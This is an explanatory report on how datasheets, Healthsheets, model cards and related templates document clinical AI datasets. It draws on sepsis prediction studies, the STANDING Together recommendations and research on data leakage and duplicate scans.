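# Dataset documentation and model cards in clinical AI

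## What dataset documents and model cards are, and who reads them

Dataset documents and model cards are structured descriptions that accompany a dataset or a trained AI model, written for people who did not build it. In a datasheet, a dataset's makers give written answers to a set of questions about its purpose, contents, collection, labelling, uses and upkeep. A healthsheet, introduced in 2022, is a version for health data. A model card is a short report on a trained model's intended use, data, performance (overall and by patient group) and limits. In clinical AI, most of the people who must judge a model never see the data behind it, and these documents are often their only source of information about that data.

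A hospital committee weighing a sepsis model is in this position. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. Early treatment saves lives, so many American hospitals run software that scores each patient's risk. One of the most widely used products comes from Epic Systems, a vendor of electronic health records. Hundreds of hospitals installed the first version, from 2018, and it did badly in several outside tests. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in those outside tests.

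Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that the problem was poor generalisation, and they point to two features of the model's data. The inputs included antibiotic orders, which usually mean that a doctor already suspects infection. The developer had also judged the model against "nonclinical outcome labels". A committee could have asked about both before switching the model on, and an adequate description of the data would have covered them.

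Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong and colleagues report that the company's own tests gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, and they cite a Microsoft Teams meeting as the source. When they tested the model at four health systems, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92. The score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one system and 37 at another, so a committee could not have used even an accurate figure from elsewhere to decide where to set its alarm.

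Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Massachusetts, faced the choice with this second version. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic developed the model on data from three other health systems and makes the full details of its development available to customers. Before considering clinical use, the network trained the model on its own patients and then ran it without showing clinicians the scores. Few hospitals can do that for every product. Data can also pass through more organizations than it did here. *From Data Stewardship to Model Stewardship* describes records going from a hospital to an aggregator and then to an AI company, which uses them to build a product it sells to institutions whose patients were never in the data.

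### How a clinical model learns

Models of this kind learn from examples. Each example pairs a patient's record (age, vital signs, laboratory results) with a label, which is the answer the model should learn to predict. Here, the label is whether the patient developed sepsis. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The algorithm has no other information about the correct answers, so if the labels are systematically wrong, the model learns the error, and a test against the same labels will count the error as correct.

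Developers divide their examples into three parts. They fit the model on the first, the training data, and use the second to compare a few candidate versions and keep the best. Machine-learning researchers usually call the second part validation data, but the US medical regulator, the FDA, prefers "tuning data" in its glossary because "validation" already has a legal definition in device regulation. Developers hold back the third part, the test data, until the end, because a good score on examples already used in development is poor evidence of how the model will perform on new patients.

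A British hospital study, *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*, used 29,084 hospital stays for training, 7,272 for validation and 9,177 in the first of two test sets. The researchers made sure that no patient had stays in both the training set and that test set. Otherwise the model could have done well partly because it had been trained on the same patients.

Medical researchers also use "validation" to mean testing a finished model on new patients, often at another hospital, as Wong and colleagues do in their title. A committee that reads "validated on 7,000 patients" should ask which meaning the vendor intends.

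The reference standard is the procedure that people accept as the best available truth when they judge labels or predictions. In medicine it may be a biopsy or a panel of specialists. For sepsis it is often a rule that a computer applies to the patient's record. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic when a standard organ-failure score rose by two points or more around the time of a suspected infection. They inferred that an infection was suspected from a body fluid culture combined with antibiotics.

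There are other rules for defining sepsis, and the choice among them changes a model's measured performance. Dutta and colleagues scored the same model on the same 198,494 hospital visits against three definitions. Under a definition that hospitals use for quality reporting, there were 2,366 cases and the AUROC was 0.94. Under the definition common in research, there were 5,832 cases and the AUROC was 0.89, and under one designed for public health surveillance, there were 3,881 cases and the AUROC was 0.85. But the alarms were most often right under the research definition, which the hospitals had used to train the model. A committee can learn little from any one of these figures unless the vendor names the reference standard.

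### Data structure

Data structure means how a dataset is put together. Five questions cover it, and Mass General Brigham's test of the sepsis model provides example answers.

| Question | Answer from Dutta and colleagues |
|---|---|
| What is one record? | One hospital visit or stay, with a new risk score every 15 minutes |
| Who is included? | Adults at nine hospitals, March to August 2024, without visits of under an hour and a few other groups |
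| How did the team split the data? | About 250,000 visits from January to May 2023 for training; 198,494 later visits for testing; no overlap |
| What is missing, and what did the team do about it? | Blank entries for oxygen delivery became "room air"; the model handled other gaps as they stood |
| Who or what assigned the labels? | Database queries for each sepsis definition, with a check of 35 randomly chosen patient records |

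These details can greatly change how well a model appears to perform. The first, the choice of unit, is an example. Wong and colleagues evaluated a sepsis model in two ways, using the same patients and alarm thresholds. When they treated a whole hospital visit as the unit, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the model had sepsis. When they treated each score as the unit and asked whether sepsis followed within four hours, the share fell to between 2% and 4%.

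The choice of which patients to include matters as much. Two-thirds of the visits at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits that ended without admission, and almost none of those patients had sepsis. They are comparatively easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis, so including them raises the overall AUROC. Under the research definition, the AUROC was 0.89 for all patients and 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department, who are arguably the ones a ward doctor cares about.

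### Where the documents come from

The datasheet for datasets came from machine-learning research and is modelled on electronics, where every capacitor or resistor comes with a sheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset should have one too. The researchers posted a first draft in March 2018 and revised the sheet's questions over roughly two years, trying them on two well-known datasets and with product teams at two large American technology companies. They reworded questions that invited a bare yes or no, and took advice from lawyers. The final version appeared in 2021 in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. The researchers insist that people should fill in the sheet by hand, because much of its purpose is to make a dataset's creators think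 about what they are doing.

The analogy between datasheets for datasets and those for electronic components is imperfect. International standards specify how to test electronic components, so figures from different manufacturers can be compared. Datasets have no such standard tests, so the value of a dataset's datasheet depends on what its makers knew and were willing to write down.

Model cards followed within the year. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), presented in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed a record of one to two pages for every released model, with results broken down by group. Their two worked examples, a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector, were not clinical. They meant the card to complement the datasheet. The card has a section on training data, but they acknowledge that this "may not be possible to provide in practice" and accept a minimum,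 such as how various factors are distributed in the data. A vendor can therefore follow the template and leave the hospital committee's first question largely unanswered.

### Who reads them

Gebru and colleagues wrote mainly for people who make or use datasets. Users, typically researchers or developers, have to decide whether the data suit their task. Mitchell and colleagues listed seven groups of readers for the model card, including people affected by a model, who might use the card to seek a remedy.

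In clinical AI, the readers also include regulators, who decide whether a product may be sold as a medical device. *Chapter 8. Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, sets out principles of good practice that show what regulators look for in data: participants who represent the intended patients, training data independent of test data, and reference datasets built with the best available methods.

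Hospital committees decide whether a product should be used in their own wards. Hackensack Meridian Health, an American network, requires every use of AI, including vendors' products, to pass a structured review, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* page. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a review of published frameworks, recommends that such committees check whether the training data are representative. It also recommends that they include data scientists, clinicians, lawyers, ethicists and patients, so the same document has to serve readers with very different backgrounds.

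Duke University (2024) noted that senior executives or the head of a single business unit can make the final decision to buy, rather than the committee. These buyers choose among vendors and draft contracts, and they tend to work from questionnaires. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) has an appendix with about fifteen pages of questions for vendors.

A clinician has the narrower decision of whether to act on a particular output for a particular patient. *Essential Concepts in Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for paediatric staff, tells them to ask whether the training population matches their own in age, sex and disease prevalence, what defined the ground truth (another name for the reference standard), and how the developers handled missing values. Potential users interviewed for *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of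 AI*, a European study, wanted to know much the same from vendors, starting with what the tool is for and how good it is.

Patients who are told about the model decide whether to accept care that involves it. Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, showed 18 heart patients mock labels for two imaginary products, a smartwatch app and a monitor for use during surgery. The patients wanted more detail than the labels gave. They also wanted to know whether a regulator had cleared the product and whether their own clinicians recommended it, which no description of the data can supply. The sample is too small to represent patients in general, but the answers suggest that a document that satisfies an auditor may leave out what a patient wants to know.

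All these readers are reviewers, in that they must judge a model they did not build. Outside auditors and journal referees are reviewers too, and they often have the least access.

### Three claims about a document

People who argue for documentation often fail to separate three claims: that a document exists, that it is complete and true, and that it changes somebody's decision. Each claim needs its own evidence. Looking for the document is enough to establish the first, but it matters who can see it, since a vendor may show customers what it withholds from outsiders. Establishing the second requires comparing the document with the data or with an independent record of them. Establishing the third requires finding out what people decide with the document and what they decide without it.

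The inventors of the datasheet did not claim that filling one in guarantees completeness or truth. When Gebru and colleagues wrote an example for a dataset that others had made, they had to answer some questions with "Unknown", and they expected that even a dataset's own creators would sometimes be unable to answer. In a later draft of *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) added that they did not intend datasheets as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition". The final version omits that sentence but does not contradict it.

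Documentation can also cover a point fully and still be wrong about it. The University of California, Irvine, Heart Disease dataset, which four medical centres collected in the 1980s, is a standard dataset for teaching and testing machine learning. Its documentation gives four codes for chest pain, from 1 for typical angina (the classic pain of heart disease) to 4 for no symptoms. Pattabhi (2026) showed in *Typical Angina, Reversed* that this order is backwards. In the raw records of three of the centres, 93% to 96% of the patients with code 4 had all three classic features of angina. For the fourth centre, Cleveland, the regression results that the original doctors published in the 1980s can be reproduced only with the codes reversed. The wrong descriptions were already in use by 1990.

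Ordinary testing could not have exposed this, because the variable is an input rather than the label, and a conventional model only needs its codes to be consistent. Pattabhi's logistic regression made identical predictions whichever way the codes were named. A model card for such a model could therefore report its accuracy correctly but describe its patients wrongly. The mistake does damage once somebody reads the names. Of 32 published papers in Pattabhi's sample that said whether a type of chest pain raised or lowered the risk, the documentation had misled 22, and nine of those gave a medical explanation for the backwards result. None of the 124 papers that Pattabhi could read mentioned the reversal. The wrong names also affected language models that read each patient's record as text. Given only age, sex and chest pain, three of them had AUROCs 0.12 to 0.33 lower with the documented names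 than with the corrected ones.

So a false document can change what its readers conclude, but accurate information may not change practice. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of its sepsis model in August 2025, although several published tests had found that it performed poorly and a replacement had been available since 2022. Some may have had good reasons to wait, such as the work of training the new version on local patients' data.

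## What a datasheet for a health dataset asks

Gebru and colleagues divided the datasheet into seven sections that roughly follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (including cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* (Heinke, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of questions as 56. The final text of the datasheet has 57 bulleted items, but seven of these only invite "any other comments", which leaves 50 questions on specific topics.

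A dataset's makers should read the questions on composition, collection and preprocessing before they start work, and answer them once they have finished. If a hospital team reads them and realizes it doesn't know how it will record ethnicity, it can still change its plan, whereas after collection it would have to go back to the patients.

### The seven sections

The motivation section includes "For what purpose was the dataset created?" and "Who funded the creation of the dataset?" Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to state their reasons and disclose financial interests. *Healthsheet* (Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues, 2022), which adapts the datasheet to health data, notes that tobacco companies paid for research on lung cancer. It also notes that cystic fibrosis, which mainly affects white people, attracts considerably more research money than sickle cell disease, which mainly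 affects Black people, although the two are similarly severe. Funders therefore influence which datasets exist, as well as what they contain.

Composition is the longest section. Its first questions are what the instances (the individual records) represent and how many there are. In health data, a figure of 10,000 could refer to patients, admissions, scans or images, because one patient may have several admissions, each with several scans, and each scan may consist of many images. Another question is "Is any information missing from individual instances?", and makers should give the reason. A laboratory value may be absent because a machine failed or because no doctor thought the test necessary, and only the second reason gives a user information about the patient. If the records are a sample from a larger set, makers should say whether the sample is representative and how they checked. For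 data about people, they should also say which subpopulations the dataset identifies, and in what proportions.

The collection section includes the question "How was the data associated with each instance acquired?" Makers have to say which values were observed directly, reported by people or inferred from other data, and whether they verified the reported and inferred ones. In a hospital record, these might be a blood pressure reading, a pain score and a diagnosis that a program inferred from billing codes. Another question is "Over what timeframe was the data collected?", which matters because tests and treatments change. Others cover whether people knew of the collection and consented to it. Gebru and colleagues also wanted detail here because researchers who cannot obtain a dataset may be able to build a similar one from the description. This is useful in medicine, where privacy law keeps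 many datasets closed.

In the short preprocessing section, makers say what they did to the data, whether they kept the raw version, and whether others can have the software they used. Gebru and colleagues give the example of text reduced to a "bag-of-words", a tally of the words in it, which is useless for any task that depends on word order. The sepsis researchers similarly changed clinical data when they read blank oxygen entries at Mass General Brigham as "room air". That choice may suit a sepsis model, but it would mislead anyone studying how often staff leave the field blank, unless they could get the original records.

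In the uses section, makers list the tasks people have already used the dataset for and answer "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" They should also mention anything about the data that could lead to unfair treatment of a group. Gebru and colleagues concede that makers cannot foresee every use and often lack the demographic information needed to find such unfairness. An empty answer is therefore weak evidence that there is no problem.

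A reviewer can learn a good deal from the answers about distribution and maintenance. Distribution covers licences, fees and "export controls or other regulatory restrictions", which can determine whether a company may train a product on the data. The licence of MIMIC-III, a widely used database of intensive care records, permits only scientific research, as Rostamzadeh and colleagues note. The maintenance questions include "Is there an erratum?" and whether older versions will remain available. A user of the Heart Disease dataset would look in an erratum for a correction of its reversed chest-pain codes.

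### Why a yes or no is not enough

Many of the questions are worded as yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a label or target associated with each instance?" This one is followed by a request for a description, which is what a reviewer needs. For a sepsis dataset, "yes" would be true but of little use to a reviewer. A useful answer states which definition of sepsis was used, because a model's measured performance depends on it.

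In a template that Microsoft distributes, Gebru and colleagues write that the questions "are not intended to serve as a checklist" and that datasheets are useful only if dataset makers are open. Asking for a description can discourage lazy answers but not prevent them, because a maker can still write only "Yes: sepsis."

The trials with product teams changed how the datasheet handles law. An early version had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, which the teams tended to leave unanswered. They answered more of these questions when the researchers spread them among the other sections. On the lawyers' advice, the researchers removed questions that asked outright whether a dataset complied with regulations. They replaced them with factual questions, such as whether people consented and how they could withdraw consent. A dataset's maker can answer these without giving a legal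 opinion, and a reader who knows the law can judge whether the dataset complies.

In their 2020 draft, Gebru and colleagues still asked how much money and energy it had taken to collect the data. They also warned that a datasheet might expose an organisation to legal risk, for instance by revealing proprietary information. The final version omits both, though a vendor's lawyers are likely to consider the legal risk anyway.

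### The Healthsheet

The general datasheet has one question on what the labels are and a few on how the dataset's makers processed the data, but none on which scanner produced an image or which patients were eligible for a study. To fill such gaps, Rostamzadeh and colleagues at Google Research drafted a health version from the literature, discussed it with 21 experts and tried it on three public datasets.

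The experts included seven with clinical backgrounds and six who did machine-learning research on health, with others from law, privacy, bioethics and product development. The team recruited them by email and through referrals from earlier interviewees. Interviews lasted between 30 minutes and three hours. The main complaints were that descriptions of the data were scattered or missing, that nobody could tell how the labels were created, and that it was unclear who had been eligible for inclusion. One interviewee described having to ask data providers whether "sex" meant sex at birth or the gender a person identified with.

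All 21 interviewees said they would use Healthsheets if datasets came with them. Saying so didn't commit them to anything, and people who agree to a long interview about documentation probably care about it more than most. The interviewees were less hopeful that dataset creators would write Healthsheets. Several said that researchers get little credit for creating datasets, and one interviewee could imagine the maker of an unusual dataset preferring to hide its peculiarities.

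Interviewees disagreed about a draft question on the demographic make-up of the team behind a dataset, which was proposed because a team's background can affect which diseases it studies. Most wanted to keep it. Four thought that questions about patients, labels and the team's expertise deserved priority, and two of those four wanted to remove or change the demographic question. One objected that once a dataset exists, knowing who made it may explain why they created it but helps very little in interpreting the data. The revised datasheet kept the question and added another about expertise.

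By Heinke and colleagues' count, the finished Healthsheet has 83 questions in 11 sections. The main additions are:

- **Versions.** Which release does the sheet describe, and what changed since the last one? Hospital databases grow for years, and researchers publish their own cut-down versions.
- **Inclusion and accessibility.** Who could take part, and in which languages? People with multiple sclerosis may have tremor or poor eyesight, so a study that collects data through a phone app can lose some of the patients it most needs.
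- **Demographic information.** Who assigned the categories: the patient, a clinician or a database?
- **Devices.** Which scanner, heart monitor or phone produced the measurements?
- **Labels.** Who assigned them, by what rule, and how often did the labellers agree?
- **Limits on generalisation.** One question is "were healthy patients recorded on one device and diseased patients on another?" If so, a model can score well by recognising the device.

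The three test datasets hold different kinds of data. MIMIC-III contains the health records of 46,520 patients from the intensive care units of one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. MSOAC contains clinical trial data on multiple sclerosis. Floodlight is a continually growing set of measurements that patients with multiple sclerosis take with their smartphones. For each dataset, the team first answered the original datasheet to see what that datasheet missed, and later went through the finished Healthsheet.

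The answers were hard to find even for public datasets. The team searched official websites, code repositories, papers and news articles, and seldom found what it needed in one place. How each field had been recorded was among the hardest details to establish. Only MIMIC-III came with summary statistics, and the team had to guess Floodlight's funder from the website.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues published their completed sheet for MIMIC-III, which shows both the value and the weakness of the exercise. It records that the hospital changed its intensive care record system in 2008, so earlier and later data may differ for reasons unrelated to patients. But the entire labelling section is blank because MIMIC-III comes without labels and researchers create their own for each task, so a reviewer of a model trained on it would also need a sheet from whoever made the labels. At least one answer also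 seems wrong. Under records excluded during preprocessing, the sheet gives a research article's criteria for a group of patients whose breathing tubes had been removed, but that article used MIMIC-IV, a later version. The team did not help create the database, and it recommends that a dataset's owners verify what outsiders write.

For dataset owners, the problem is the work involved. Heinke and colleagues needed more than 15 people and over two months to complete a Healthsheet for their own diabetes dataset, AI-READI.

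### Three other templates

The Dataset Nutrition Label comes from the Data Nutrition Project, a non-profit research initiative, and is modelled on food labels. The first version, in 2018, combined written descriptions with statistical summaries of the data. The 2020 and 2022 versions switched to interactive panels with icons that show the main facts at a glance. The panels are based on 51 questions, many of them borrowed from the datasheet. Dataset makers complete and share the label on the project's website. It is the only one of the templates with questions about who wrote the documentation, how well they knew the dataset and whom they consulted, which are sensible questions given the problems with the MIMIC-III datasheet.

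In 2020, a Google Research team proposed an unnamed approach that Heinke and colleagues call Accountability Documentation. It is based on software engineering, where a team writes down what a program must do before building it and keeps records at each later stage. The approach uses three documents instead of one to cover the stages of a dataset's development. They include topics that the other templates leave out, such as the cost and ethical impact of collecting the data, and related datasets and documents. The approach is better suited to an organisation still planning a dataset than to an outsider trying to reconstruct the history of an old one.

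Another Google Research team published the Data Card in 2022. It is a structured summary in 15 themes, each with several fields, and makers can add or drop parts to suit the dataset. The team designed it for a wide readership, including people who make product and policy decisions, but many of its distinguishing features are technical. They include statistics for every data field, the treatment of outliers, and how people annotated and validated the data. A developer could use these to spot an implausible range of blood pressures, for example, before training a model.

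### The STANDING Together recommendations

STANDING Together (standards for data diversity, inclusivity and generalisability) specifies what health dataset documentation should contain but leaves the format open. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) set out its 29 recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, 18 on documenting datasets and 11 on using them. They suggest that dataset makers consider the datasheet or the Healthsheet as a structure.

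Six of the 18 items cover what the dataset is, where it came from and how it has changed over time. Three cover the groups of people in it, and six cover sources of bias. The last three cover ethics and governance, public participation, and any earlier assessments of bias or social impact. Much of this requires judgement as well as fact. Makers should point out groups at risk of worse health outcomes, and measurements that are less reliable for some people than for others. For example, pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, give readings that are too high in people with darker skin, so a dataset that includes these readings should carry a warning. Makers should also flag labels at high risk of bias, including proxy labels such as the cost of care used in place of the need for care.

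In some countries, a record of a person's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment, and a rare combination of attributes can identify someone even without a name. In such cases, Alderman and colleagues recommend reporting group totals and leaving the attribute out of individual records.

The recommendations came from a Delphi study, in which a panel votes on proposals over several rounds and the organisers revise the wording in between. A review of existing standards and a survey produced 30 draft items. In the online rounds, participants rated each item from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include" and added comments. The first round had 194 participants, the second had 106, and the third, which dealt with a single late proposal, had 71. The organisers also held a public consultation and took advice from a group of 34 people in 14 countries.

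Twenty-six people met in Birmingham, England, for two days in June 2023 to make the final decisions. An item needed at least 70% of the votes to be kept, and if 10% or more abstained, the group had to discuss it again. The group removed three items and added one.

Alderman and colleagues report that more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. That breadth matters more for the comments than for the selection of items. In the online vote, an item would have been dropped only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it, and no item was dropped. The organisers acknowledge that tired respondents may simply have accepted most of what they saw. Still, participants from many countries could object to wording that made sense only in one. The text names caste and tribe, for example, as categories that matter in some places but not others.

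### How the templates compare

Heinke and colleagues studied how much the five templates overlap and how well they match the STANDING Together recommendations. The templates were hard to compare directly because they use different wording for similar questions. The researchers therefore broke every question into items, each a simple statement of one piece of information, such as "Details about the funding of the dataset". Six annotators each took one document, either a template or the recommendations. They then went through all the items together and settled disagreements by discussion. A language model also scored how similar the items were in meaning, and the researchers checked the closest pairs by hand for duplicates.

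They found 138 distinct items across the five templates. Of these, 76 (55%) appear in only one.

| Template | Distinct items | Items in no other template |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | 47 | 1 |
| Dataset Nutrition Label | 43 | 14 |
| Accountability Documentation | 49 | 21 |
| Healthsheet | 67 | 12 |
| Data Card | 53 | 28 |

The Healthsheet contains 98% of the datasheet's items, so someone who completes it for a health dataset gains almost nothing by also filling in the datasheet. Filling in the Data Card would add more, since more than half of its items appear nowhere else.

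The STANDING Together recommendations on documentation contain 51 items. Of the five templates compared, the Healthsheet covers the most items (29, or 57%) and the Data Card covers the fewest (16, or 31%). Thirteen items appear in none of the templates, including competing interests, attempts to reduce bias, and bias that labelling may have introduced. A hospital could therefore receive any of these templates fully completed and still have to ask the vendor about all three.

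These figures depend on how the annotators divided the questions into items, as Heinke and colleagues acknowledge. The annotators merged two funding questions from the Nutrition Label into one item but split a datasheet question about distribution into two. The only item they counted as unique to the datasheet is the risk that someone could identify individuals, yet they also counted measures to prevent re-identification as unique to the Healthsheet. Another team might have treated those as one subject.

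The finding on labelling bias is open to the same doubt. The Healthsheet asks how many people labelled each record, what guidelines they followed, how often they agreed, and whether any subjective source of information could make the answers inconsistent. A reader with full answers to these questions would know most of what matters about bias in the labels. On a strict reading, however, Heinke and colleagues are right, because no question requires the dataset's maker to name the bias and describe its likely effect.

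The Healthsheet also had an advantage in this comparison. Alderman and colleagues say they drew many of their documentation items from the Healthsheet and the datasheet, and two of the Healthsheet's authors helped write the recommendations. Its 57% score is partly a result of this overlap, which makes the score less impressive and the gaps more significant.

All of this describes blank templates, and completed ones may contain more or less. Dataset makers can add anything to a Data Card, and careless ones can leave most of a Healthsheet empty. Heinke and colleagues found hardly any health datasets that use one of the five templates.

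### Adding risk and legal fields

In *Datasheets for Healthcare AI*, Siddik and Pandit (2024) propose a template that covers two of the missing subjects, bias and its reduction, and adds a good deal of law. They identified 18 fields in the datasheet and expanded them to 55, in 10 sections. A dataset's maker would state how likely its mix of patients is to cause particular kinds of bias, what has been done about it, and what a user should still do. Other fields cover the level of risk, the laws that apply, the chance that patients could be re-identified, and whether anyone has done an impact assessment of the kind that European data protection law can require. The template also comes in a machine-readable format, so a program could check it for gaps or pass the answers to a risk assessment.

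Siddik and Pandit's proposal reverses two decisions by Gebru and colleagues, who removed questions that called for legal judgement and tried to draw out descriptions. Siddik and Pandit ask the maker to rate legal risk, and a field that accepts "low" or "high" invites a one-word answer. A hospital with 200 datasets can sort them by risk rating, which it cannot do with written descriptions, but the rating is of little use unless the maker explains it.

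Siddik and Pandit overstate the case for a new template. They report finding no documentation method specific to clinical or medical research, although the Healthsheet had been out for two years. Their comparison table also marks demographic information as absent from the datasheet, but the datasheet asks about subpopulations and their distribution. Their template has had little testing. They looked for real datasets on the data-sharing sites Kaggle and Hugging Face, but most lacked even the basic information that existing templates request. They ended up filling in the fields for datasets they had made up.

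## Questions about who and what is in the data

A reviewer can check many performance claims against the composition answers without seeing any patient records. The table below uses an imaginary chest X-ray dataset and pairs each usable answer with one that gives a reviewer little information.

| Question | Usable answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is one record? | One X-ray; 12,400 X-rays from 8,150 patients | "12,400 cases" |
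| How did you split the data? | By patient: 6,520 for training (610 with pneumonia), 1,630 for testing (155) | "A random 80/20 split" |
| Are there duplicates? | We compared all images by content and removed 212 copies | "We cleaned the data" |
| Does it overlap with other datasets? | 2,000 X-rays come from a named public dataset, version 2 | "Public and private sources" |
| Who was included? | Every adult X-rayed in the emergency department; we removed 310 blurred images | "Suitable images of good quality" |
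| Which sites and devices? | Patients with and without pneumonia for each hospital and scanner | "Multiple centres" |
| When? | X-rays taken from March 2019 to June 2022, with yearly counts | "Released in 2025" |
| Who are the patients? | Patients and pneumonia cases by age band, sex and ethnic group | "A diverse population" |
| What is missing? | Ethnicity for 18% of patients, mostly at one hospital that did not ask | "We handled missing data appropriately" |

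### One record or one patient

A public malaria dataset from the US National Institutes of Health has 27,558 images of single blood cells, but the cells come from slides of about 200 patients. Cells from the same slide share a patient and a stain, so the dataset provides much less evidence about new patients than its size suggests.

The problem gets worse when developers randomly split the cells in such data into training and test sets, because nearly every slide then ends up in both sets, which inflates the test score. This is a form of leakage, in which information from the test set gets into training. *MalariaNet*, a 2026 study of malaria detection on small, cheap chips, reports that most users of this dataset split it by cell, even though every filename includes the slide's identifier. The first version of *MalariaNet* also split the data by cell.

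Leakage can change a result greatly. Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed 44 studies of neural networks, many of them trained on brain scans. A three-dimensional scan consists of many slices, and neighbouring slices from one person look almost the same. In one of the studies, accuracy was 94% when the slices were split between training and test sets without regard to whose they were, and 66% on the same data when each person's slices were kept in the same set.

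In the review, reported accuracies ranged from 66% to 90% in the 27 studies that clearly split their data by patient, and from 95% to 99% in the six with a high risk of leakage. This comparison is weaker evidence because the studies also differed in their data and tasks, and some of the high-risk studies had other serious flaws.

Young and colleagues also found that the share of studies using high-risk methods fell from 67% in 2016–2019 to 10% in 2022–2023. But the earlier period included only three studies, so the 67% represents two papers. An August 2026 review, *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, found that about 31% of its studies used slices or patches of scans, and that few of those reported whether they had kept each patient's images together.

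A usable answer about how the data was split gives the number of patients in each part and confirms that no patient is in more than one. *Novel metaheuristic optimized latent diffusion framework for automated oral disease detection* comes close, listing 5,894 patients for training, 1,263 for tuning and 1,263 for testing, with the average number of X-rays per patient and the age and sex distribution of each part. The researchers used anonymised patient numbers, which allowed them to keep each patient's X-rays in one part without identifying anyone.

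The table shows that all 12 conditions occur in every part, but not how many cases of each. The image counts are also exactly 70%, 15% and 15% of the total, which is unlikely to happen by chance when patients have between one and eight images each and all of a patient's images must stay in the same part. The researchers may have chosen patients to reach those totals, but the table does not show whether they did.

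Some datasets lack the information needed to answer these questions well. The public archive used in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a 2026 study, has 1,224 microscope images from 230 patients but no patient or slide identifiers. The researchers state that they cannot split it by patient and that they checked only for leakage detectable from the images. Disclosing this is more useful than saying nothing, which is common. In *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a 2026 review of AI for dental X-rays, the reviewers found confirmation of a split by patient in only four of 16 publications. They advise editors and referees to treat an unstated splitting method as a red flag.

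### Duplicates and overlapping datasets

Splitting by patient works only if each patient has a single identifier. That condition often fails when developers combine public datasets, because the same scan may appear in several of them under different names. *Dataset Collections* (Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues, 2026) looked for such copies among 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets.

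The usual way to find identical files is to compare their checksums, short codes that change completely if a file changes at all. Checksums therefore miss copies that have been compressed or saved in another format. Kirchhoff and colleagues instead shrank each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 points and recorded whether each point was brighter or darker than the scan's median. This gave each scan a code of 4,096 ones and zeros, and they treated two scans as duplicates if their codes differed in at most 100 places.

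Using this method, variations on it and manual tracing of the datasets' origins, the researchers found at least 118,487 duplicate pairs. Removing the extra copies would shrink the collection by only 7.2%, but they were spread across many datasets. When the researchers counted 782 datasets from one brain-imaging site as a single dataset, 253 datasets remained, and 136 of these shared at least one scan with another.

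A loss of 7% hardly matters for training, but overlap between training and test data can invalidate a test. LiTS, a popular set of liver scans, is part of two larger datasets, and AbdomenAtlas 1.1 includes both. A developer who trained a model on AbdomenAtlas 1.1 and tested it on LiTS might in good faith call the test external, although the model was trained on the same scans.

A statement that the developers removed duplicates should say how they found them. Kirchhoff and colleagues tested their method for detecting duplicate scans by checking 5,000 pairs by eye. Of the 1,000 pairs the method had flagged, 989 were true duplicates. Of the 4,000 it had not flagged, 974 were also duplicates, many of them different versions of the same scan, such as images taken before and after injecting contrast dye. Each of those pairs consisted of a scan and its closest match, so the miss rate among all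 possible pairs would be far lower. Still, a developer who used only this method would leave many copies in place. The method can also miss copies that have been rotated, flipped or cropped.

The best protection is a record of where each scan came from. Kirchhoff and colleagues propose keeping this record in a short machine-readable form called MAP. Makers of a collection use it to list the source datasets, whether they used all or part of each, what they changed, and how they handled duplicates. The form covers much less than a datasheet, but it can still be hard to complete because makers often do not know the full history of their sources. For older datasets, the researchers offer a website where users can compare their scans with about 526,000 stored codes.

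### Copies without their documents

Anyone can upload a copy of a public medical dataset to Kaggle or Hugging Face. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) counted copies of the skin images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which many researchers use to train models to recognise melanoma. In May 2024, Kaggle had 640 related datasets totalling 2.35 terabytes, about 60 times the size of the original challenge datasets (38 gigabytes). Some uploaders had cropped the images or added annotations. Several versions with around 13,000 downloads gave no source or no licence.

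Uploaders often keep only the images and disease labels, because training a model requires nothing else. Patient identifiers, age, sex and scanner details are lost, so later users can't split the data by patient or check results by group. A dataset's contents may also not match its name. One Kaggle dataset called "ACDC lung" contains images of hearts, apparently because two medical imaging challenges have the same initials.

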